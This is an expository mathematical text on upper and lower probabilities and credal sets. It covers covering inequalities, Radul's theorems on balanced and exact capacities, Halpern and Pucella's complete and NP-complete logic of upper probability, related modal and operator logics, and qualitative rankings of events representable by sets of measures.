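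Approximation by open sets is a reasonable requirement for closed events but not for all events. *How subadditive are subadditive capacities?* (O'Brien and Vervaat, 1994) gives an example on the unit square, essentially due to Bent Fuglede. The measures are the uniform distributions on the vertical lines. Let B consist of the upper half of each line with x ≤ 1/2 and the lower half of each line with x > 1/2. Every measure gives B probability 1/2. But any open set that contains B also contains the whole of each line just to the right of x = 1/2, so the open set has upper probability 1.

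O'Brien and Vervaat also report a topological version of Anger and Lembcke's covering inequality. A suitably regular function v on a locally compact space is a supremum of additive functions if and only if n·v(K) ≤ v(K₁) + … + v(Kₘ) whenever the compact sets K₁, …, Kₘ cover the compact set K at least n times. The constant k does not appear because the total masses of the additive functions are not fixed.

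### Lower bounds on closed events

The Riesz step can raise the probability of a closed event but never lower it, so lower bounds on closed events survive without any help from continuity. This is why finite lists are enough in a theorem by Radul (2023), in *Balanced capacities*. Let ν be an increasing function on the closed events of a compact Hausdorff space, with ν(∅) = 0, ν(X) = 1 and the same kind of continuity as in Topsøe's theorem. Radul proves that some regular, countably additive probability measure is at least ν on every closed event if and only if

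λ₁ν(A₁) + … + λₘν(Aₘ) ≤ 1

for all closed events and non-negative weights such that the weights of the events containing any given state total at most 1. This is the Bondareva-Shapley theorem for compact spaces. The preprint, *On balanced capacities* (Radul, 2021), gives a proof that extends a linear function step by step, as in the Hahn-Banach theorem, and then applies the Riesz theorem.

Radul's theorem is consistent with Bartl and Pintér's example. In the compact topology on the natural numbers, the set of all numbers except 0 is not closed, so the theorem does not require a measure to satisfy the lower bound on that set. The point mass at 0 satisfies all the other lower bounds.

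An envelope also requires some measure to attain or approach each bound. Radul (2026) shows in *On exact capacities* that a closed convex set of measures on [0, 1] need not attain its lower probability on a closed event. For each n, let μₙ assign probability 1/n to the point 0 and the rest to the point 1/n. The lower probability of {0} is 0, but every measure in the closed convex hull gives {0} a positive probability. In this example, a measure outside the set attains the bound. It puts probability 1/2 on the point 1/2 and 1/(m − 1) − 1/m on each point 1/m with m ≥ 3. Suppose a closed event contains 0, and let 1/n be the smallest point of the sequence outside it. The event's lower probability is 1/n, which is also the total probability this measure gives to the points below 1/n. Whether the core always contains such a measure is an open problem.

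### Where finite additivity is enough

In a 2025 lecture, Miranda lists among the drawbacks of credal sets the lack of a satisfactory characterisation of convex sets of countably additive probabilities. In the finite case, coherence provides the characterisation. The conditions available for countably additive probabilities all have limitations. Continuity along all decreasing sequences is simple but rules out contamination, the topological conditions depend on a choice of closed sets, and Bartl and Pintér's condition requires limits over all countably additive measures.

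The gap matters for theorems about limits. *Law of large numbers for non-additive measures* (2008) extends its results to upper envelopes of finitely additive measures, provided the set contains a countably additive measure or consists entirely of countably additive measures. The gap also matters to anyone who wants prices to withstand infinitely many simultaneous purchases.

On some infinite algebras, every finitely additive measure is countably additive. One example, for infinite sequences of trials with finitely many outcomes each, is the algebra of finitary events, which depend on only finitely many trials. The space of sequences is compact and every finitary event is closed, so a decreasing sequence of finitary events with empty intersection reaches ∅ after finitely many steps. Countable additivity follows.

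The logic of Halpern and Pucella is not affected either. A formula involves only finitely many events, and these divide the states into finitely many pieces. Given any finitely additive measure, one can choose a state in each non-empty piece and move all of the piece's probability to that state. The new measure is countably additive and agrees with the old one on every event in the formula.

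## A logic whose axioms are the covering inequalities

Halpern and Pucella needed a finite bound on covers because they wanted a formal system that proves every general truth about upper probabilities. Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had built such a system for ordinary probability in 1990. Halpern and Pucella kept its language, interpreted its one numerical symbol as upper probability, and replaced the additivity axiom with the covering inequalities.

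### Language and axioms

The language starts with primitive propositions p, q and so on, each of which is true or false in every state. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) combine them into propositional formulas such as p ∧ ¬q. The term l(φ) stands for the upper probability of the event that φ is true. A basic likelihood formula is a linear inequality

θ₁·l(φ₁) + … + θᵣ·l(φᵣ) ≥ α

with real numbers θ₁, …, θᵣ and α. Likelihood formulas are the combinations of basic ones by ¬, ∧ and ∨.

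A *structure* consists of a state space, an algebra of events, a credal set and a truth value for each primitive proposition in each state. To evaluate a likelihood formula, we replace each l(φ) by the upper probability of the set of states where φ is true. A formula is *valid* if it is true in every structure. We need no separate symbol for lower probabilities, because l(¬φ) ≤ 1 − β means that φ has lower probability at least β. For the bag of marbles, l(red) ≤ 0.3 ∧ l(¬red) ≤ 0.7 is true exactly when every measure in the credal set gives red probability 0.3.

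Two parts of the system are general. One consists of all tautologies (formulas that are true by their logical form alone) and the rule that f and f ⇒ g together yield g. The other, Ineq, admits every valid statement about linear inequalities, with terms l(φ) in place of the variables. Five axioms concern upper probability:

- L1: l(false) = 0.
- L2: l(true) = 1.
- L3: l(φ) ≥ 0.
- L4: l(φ₁) + … + l(φₘ) − n·l(φ) ≥ k, if the two formulas described below are tautologies.
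- L5: l(φ) = l(ψ), if φ and ψ are logically equivalent.

The tautologies in L4 express an (n,k)-cover. Let C(k) be the formula made by joining each choice of k of the formulas φ₁, …, φₘ by "and", then joining all the results by "or". C(k) is true in exactly those states where at least k of the m formulas are true. L4 requires both C(k) and φ ⇒ C(n + k) to be tautologies. The first condition makes the m formulas cover the whole space k times, and the second makes them cover φ a total of n + k times, whatever the states are.

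The axioms for ordinary probability differ only in having l(φ ∧ ψ) + l(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = l(φ) in place of L4. As in the covering theorem, L1 and L3 follow from L2 and L4. L5 also follows from them, because if φ and ψ are equivalent, each alone covers the other once, so L4 gives l(φ) ≥ l(ψ) and l(ψ) ≥ l(φ).

### The four-state function as a formula

Two propositions p and q have four combinations of truth values, which can serve as the states of the earlier example. Let both be true in a, only p in b, only q in c and neither in d. Then p is the event {a, b}, q is {a, c}, and p ∨ q is {a, b, c}. Write x for "exactly one of p and q", which is {b, c}. The function w gave p, q and x the value 1/2 each and p ∨ q the value 3/4 + ε. The system refutes these values by proving

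l(p) ≤ 1/2 ∧ l(q) ≤ 1/2 ∧ l(x) ≤ 1/2 ⇒ l(p ∨ q) ≤ 3/4.

The proof starts from the tautology p ∨ q ⇒ (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ x) ∨ (q ∧ x), so the list p, q, x covers p ∨ q twice. With n = 2 and k = 0, L4 gives l(p) + l(q) + l(x) − 2·l(p ∨ q) ≥ 0. The bound of 3/4 then follows by the arithmetic in Ineq.

The formula has no proof if the two simple inequalities replace L4. If every other primitive proposition is false in all four states, and l(φ) is the value of w on the set of states where φ is true, then every axiom of the weaker system is true and the rule of inference preserves truth, but the formula is false. So the weaker system, though sound for upper probabilities, is incomplete.

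### Completeness

The system is sound, since L4 restates the easy half of the covering theorem. It is complete if it proves every valid formula. A formula is *consistent* if the system does not prove its negation, and a set of formulas is consistent if every finite conjunction of its members is consistent. The system is therefore complete if and only if every consistent formula is true in some structure.

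The usual completeness proof in modal logic builds a single *canonical* structure whose states are the maximal consistent sets, those to which no further formula can be added consistently. Halpern and Pucella show why this method fails here. Consider the formulas l(p) > 0, l(p) ≤ 1, l(p) ≤ 1/2, l(p) ≤ 1/3 and so on. Any finite number of them are true together in a structure where l(p) is positive and small enough, so the set is consistent and some maximal consistent set contains it. But no positive number is at most 1/n for every n, so no structure makes the whole set true.

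Their proof instead constructs a separate structure for each formula f.

1. Write f as a disjunction of conjunctions. It is enough to treat one conjunction at a time, so let f be a conjunction of basic formulas and negations of basic formulas. The negations are strict inequalities.
2. Suppose that f contains N primitive propositions. Take their 2^N combinations of truth values as states. Every propositional formula in f is then equivalent to one of 2^(2^N) sets of states, and L5 lets us replace it by a standard formula for that set.
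3. Replace l of each standard formula by an unknown number. This turns f into a finite system of linear inequalities.
4. Add the inequalities that make the unknowns behave like an upper probability. They are necessary because l(p) = 1/2 ∧ l(¬p) = 0, for example, gives a system that has a solution, although the two upper probabilities must total at least 1. L1 to L3 contribute finitely many inequalities. L4 contributes infinitely many, but by the finite version of the covering theorem finitely many of them imply the rest.
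5. If the enlarged system has a solution, the solution is a set function on 2^N states that satisfies the covering condition. It is therefore the upper probability of some credal set, and f is true in the resulting structure.
6. If the system has no solution, the statement that its inequalities cannot all hold is a valid statement about linear inequalities, so Ineq admits it. L1 to L4 prove the inequalities added in step 4. What remains is a proof of ¬f.

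Step 6 depends on the finite version, because a formula can contain only finitely many inequalities. If f has no strict inequalities, the original theorem would be enough, because the unknowns lie between 0 and 1 and every condition defines a closed set, so an infinite system without a solution has a finite part without one. This argument fails for strict inequalities, which don't define closed sets. A disc, for example, is the intersection of infinitely many half-planes. No point of the disc is both as high as its highest point and to the right of it, but any finite number of half-planes that contain the disc have such a point in common. If the upper probabilities on some finite space formed a body with a curved boundary like the disc's, some formula would be false in every structure but have no refutation.

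For two propositions, there are four states and the system has 16 unknowns, so step 4 only has to add the 48 inequalities for four states. For three propositions, there are eight states and 256 unknowns, and the explicit bound derived earlier limits the lists to 256 events.

### Deciding whether a formula has a model

Solving a system with 2^(2^N) unknowns is a poor way to test whether a formula is true in some structure. Halpern and Pucella found a better test, in which the unknowns are the measures instead of the upper probabilities.

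Let |f| be the number of symbols in f, and suppose that f is true in some structure, which we may take to be finite. Let φ₁, …, φᵣ be the propositional formulas in f. Adding limits of its measures to the credal set changes no upper probability, so we can assume that for each φᵢ the set contains a measure μᵢ that gives φᵢ its upper probability. We can discard all other measures, which leaves at most |f|.

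Now take the probability that μᵢ gives to each combination of truth values as an unknown. These unknowns have to satisfy three kinds of condition:

- each μᵢ has total 1,
- no other μⱼ gives φᵢ more than μᵢ does,
- the inequalities in f hold when μᵢ(φᵢ) takes the place of l(φᵢ).

The system does not include the covering inequalities, because the unknowns already define measures. It has fewer than |f|² conditions. If such a system has a non-negative solution, it has one with at most as many positive unknowns as conditions, by an argument like the one that limited extreme covers to few events. So at most |f|² combinations of truth values need positive probability, and the others can be dropped too. The remaining probabilities are fractions whose length is polynomial in the size of f.

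A formula f that is true in some structure is therefore true in one with at most |f|² states and |f| measures. If the coefficients are integers, so that their length is well defined, a computer can check such a structure in polynomial time by calculating each maximum and testing the inequalities. Satisfiability is therefore in NP. It is also NP-hard, because a propositional formula φ is satisfiable exactly when l(φ) > 0 is, so it is NP-complete, like satisfiability in propositional logic. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues had proved the same for probability measures, inner measures and belief functions, and Halpern and Pucella conjecture that a single result explains all these cases.

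### Expectations and conditional probabilities

In *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, Halpern and Pucella replace upper probabilities of events with upper expectations of gambles. Short rules such as subadditivity then take the place of L4. The new logic is strictly more expressive for credal sets. Every formula in l has the same truth value for the earlier segment and for its core, but a formula about the gamble that pays 1 on a and −2 on b can have different truth values for the two. Satisfiability is still NP-complete.

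The two logics are equally expressive for ordinary probability, belief functions and possibility measures. For belief functions, this is because the Choquet integral turns an upper expectation into a linear expression in the terms l(φ), which the simpler language already contains.

Conditional upper probabilities do not reduce to unconditional ones in this way. Given that c did not occur, the upper probability of a is 1/2 on the segment but 4/7 on the core, so no formula in l determines it. Halpern and Pucella see no difficulty in defining a term l(φ | ψ), but they leave open what axioms it would satisfy and how it would affect the complexity of the logic.

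Expectations recover part of what is missing. If ψ has positive lower probability, the upper probability of φ given ψ is at most r exactly when a particular gamble has upper expectation at most 0. The gamble pays 1 − r if φ and ψ are both true, −r if only ψ is true, and 0 otherwise. For r = 1/2, its upper expectation is 0 on the segment and 0.05 on the core. This method works for a fixed number r, but comparing two unknown conditional probabilities would require multiplying unknowns, which a linear language does not allow.

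### Operators instead of arithmetic

Savić, Doder and Ognjanović (2017), in *Logics with Lower and Upper Probability Operators*, remove the arithmetic from the language. Their basic formulas state that the upper probability of φ, or its lower probability, is at least s, where s is a rational number between 0 and 1. Without sums of terms, L4 is no longer a formula, so they express it through bounds. Suppose that φ₁, …, φₘ have upper probabilities at most r₁, …, rₘ and form an (n,k)-cover of φ with n > 0. One axiom then gives φ an upper probability of at most

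(r₁ + … + rₘ − k)/n.

If p, q and x each have a bound of 1/2, this is again 3/4. Another axiom deals with the case n = 0. If a list covers the whole space k times, its bounds cannot all be correct if they total less than k.

Halpern and Pucella proved that every consistent formula has a model, but did not prove this for every consistent set of formulas. Savić and colleagues obtain the stronger result by allowing infinitely long proofs. One of their rules concludes that φ has lower probability at least s from infinitely many premises, which state that φ has lower probability at least s − 1/k for each integer k ≥ 1/s. This rule yields a contradiction from the formulas for which the canonical method failed, l(p) > 0 and l(p) ≤ 1/n for every n, where l(p) is the upper probability of p. If l(p) ≤ 1/n for every n, then ¬p has lower probability at least 1 − 1/n for every n, so by the rule it has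 lower probability 1. Hence l(p) = 0, which contradicts l(p) > 0.

They also extend the logic to statements about individuals. In one of their examples, several health experts estimate the probability that at least one traveller infected with the Zika virus will enter a country, and the authorities restrict the border if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold. The condition is that the upper probability of "some x has Zika" is above the threshold. Satisfiability for the propositional version is still NP-complete, because its formulas translate into Halpern and Pucella's.

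*Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2025) defines upper probability in terms of ordinary probability. It uses a many-valued logic in which the statement "α is probable" has a degree of truth equal to the probability of α. Each possible world has its own probability measure, and a modal operator takes the infimum of a statement's degree of truth over the worlds an agent cannot rule out. Applied to "α is probable", the operator gives the lower probability of α, and its dual gives the upper probability. In the paper's example, a robot fetches the right item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. For an agent who does not know whether the light is on, success has lower probability 0.2 and upper probability 0.8. The covering inequalities need no axiom because they follow from additivity in each world.

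Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár prove that deciding whether one statement follows from others is PSPACE-complete, or among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. The result holds for their full language when each world has access to finitely many others, and for a fragment of the language without that restriction. *Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (2026) gives each agent a separate probability measure and adds operators for agents' knowledge and the effects of actions.

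### Ranking events without numbers

An expert may be able to say which of two events is more likely without giving a number for either. For a single measure, the question is when a ranking of events comes from some probability measure. De Finetti listed necessary conditions. The ranking is complete and transitive, no event ranks below ∅, and adding the same disjoint event to both sides of a comparison never changes it. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that these conditions are not sufficient. Delgrande and Renne, in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, give their counterexample as four comparisons on five states, where ≺ means "is less likely than":

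{3} ≺ {1, 2}, {2, 4} ≺ {1, 3}, {1, 5} ≺ {2, 3}, {1, 2, 3} ≺ {4, 5}.

Some ranking of all 32 events contains these comparisons and satisfies de Finetti's conditions. But the four events on the left cover states 1, 2 and 3 twice and states 4 and 5 once, and so do the four on the right. So the two sides have the same total probability under any measure, and the left side cannot be smaller in all four comparisons.

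Dana Scott's *finite cancellation* condition of 1964 excludes every conflict of this kind. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains how the condition yields a complete list of axioms for a logic whose only probabilistic statements are comparisons. The list is infinite, and Delgrande and Renne object that the axioms grow exponentially in length. L4 has the same problem, since C(k) lists every choice of k formulas. Delgrande and Renne also object that Ineq presupposes arithmetic. Their own system compares finite sequences of events by total probability and needs only finitely many axiom schemes.

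Capotorti, Coletti and Vantaggi (1998), in *Non Additive Ordinal Relations Representable by Lower or Upper Probabilities*, rank events by their upper probabilities under a credal set. Such a ranking is complete and transitive, puts ∅ below Ω, and never puts an event above another that contains it. It also satisfies the *null condition*: if A ties with ∅, then B ties with A ∪ B for every event B. They state that on a finite algebra, every ranking that meets these conditions can be obtained this way.

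These conditions are sufficient for some monotone, subadditive function to represent the ranking. One such function assigns 0 to the events that tie with ∅ and values between 1/2 and 1 to the others, in the order of the ranking. Any two positive values sum to at least 1, so subadditivity holds.

They are not sufficient for a ranking by an upper probability. A counterexample on the states a, b and c ranks ∅ lowest, then {a}, {b} and {a, b} tied, then {c}, {a, c} and {b, c} tied, and Ω highest. The null condition holds because only ∅ ties with ∅. If this ranking came from a credal set, {a, c} would have an upper probability below 1, so every measure in the set would give b a probability of at least some fixed δ > 0. The upper probability of {a, b} would then exceed that of {a} by at least δ, but the two events tie.

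The missing condition concerns covers by events that all contain A:

If the events A₁, …, Aᵣ each contain A and rank equally with it, and the event E contains A and ranks below Ω, then E ∪ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aᵣ is not Ω.

The condition is necessary. Take a measure that gives A its upper probability. It gives probability 0 to the part of each Aᵢ outside A, because Aᵢ has the same upper probability as A. If the Aᵢ together covered Ω, this measure would give A probability 1, but A ranks below Ω. With four states a, b, c and d, the condition rules out an ordering in which {d} ties with {a, d}, {b, d} and {c, d} but ranks below Ω. The inequality 1 + 2v(d) ≤ v(ad) + v(bd) + v(cd) also rules this out, because the tie would force v(d) ≥ 1.

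Together with the others, this condition is sufficient on a finite space. Let v be 0 on events that tie with ∅, 1 on events that tie with Ω, and 1 − δ(A) on every other event A, where the numbers δ(A) are tiny and each is many times larger than those of the events ranked higher. For such an A, let μ spread probability v(A) evenly over the states of A that do not tie with ∅, and the remaining δ(A) evenly over the other states that do not tie with ∅ and lie in no event that contains A and ties with it. The new condition guarantees that states of this second kind exist, and that every event E that contains A and ranks between A and Ω omits at least one of them. Therefore μ(E) ≤ 1 − δ(E) = v(E). If an event omits a state of A with positive probability, its measure is much further below 1. So μ lies in the core and μ(A) = v(A). For an event that ties with Ω, the even distribution over its states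 that do not tie with ∅ lies in the core and gives the event probability 1.

*Subjective multi-prior probability* (Alon and Lehrer, 2012) uses the other meaning of "at least as likely", unanimity, in which A ≽ B if every measure in the set gives A at least the probability of B. This relation leaves some pairs unranked, such as blue and yellow in the bag of marbles, even though they have the same upper probability. Alon and Lehrer prove that, on a finite space, a relation comes from a set of measures in this way exactly when A ≽ A and A ≽ ∅ for every event A, ∅ ≽ Ω is false, and the following condition holds.

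*Generalised finite cancellation.* Let A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ be events and let k be a positive integer. Suppose each state belongs to as many events in the list A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁ with k copies of Aₙ added as in the list B₁, …, Bₙ₋₁ with k copies of Bₙ added. If Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i < n, then Bₙ ≽ Aₙ.

The condition is necessary because every measure gives the two lists the same total, so a measure that gives each Aᵢ with i < n at least as much as Bᵢ must give Bₙ at least as much as Aₙ. For sufficiency, suppose that B ≽ A is false. If I(B) − I(A) were a sum of non-negative multiples of differences I(Aᵢ) − I(Bᵢ) with Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ, the multiples could be chosen to be rational. Multiplying by a common denominator k would then give two lists as in the condition, and B ≽ A would follow. So I(B) − I(A) is not such a sum, and a separating hyperplane gives an additive function that respects all the comparisons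 but makes B smaller than A. This function is non-negative because every event is ≽ ∅, and it can be rescaled to a probability measure. Taking one such measure for each pair with B ≽ A false gives the required set, which is not empty because ∅ ≽ Ω is false.

The k copies matter because the relation may be incomplete. If {a, b} ≽ {c, d} and {a, d} ≽ {b, c}, adding the two comparisons gives 2P({a}) ≥ 2P({c}) for every measure P that satisfies both, so deriving {a} ≽ {c} requires k = 2. For a complete relation, k = 1 is enough. On infinite spaces, Alon and Lehrer also need a condition that lets one divide events into sufficiently small parts.

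Several sets of measures can produce the same relation, and Alon and Lehrer choose the largest. Walley's judgements about the football match are comparisons of this kind, and the largest set that respects them is the subject's original triangle, which upper probabilities of events could not preserve. For the bag of marbles, the only comparison that holds under every measure in the set, apart from those between an event and one it contains, is that "blue or yellow" is at least as likely as red. The largest set with this relation contains every measure that gives red at most 1/2, so the relation loses the value 0.3, which upper probabilities preserve.
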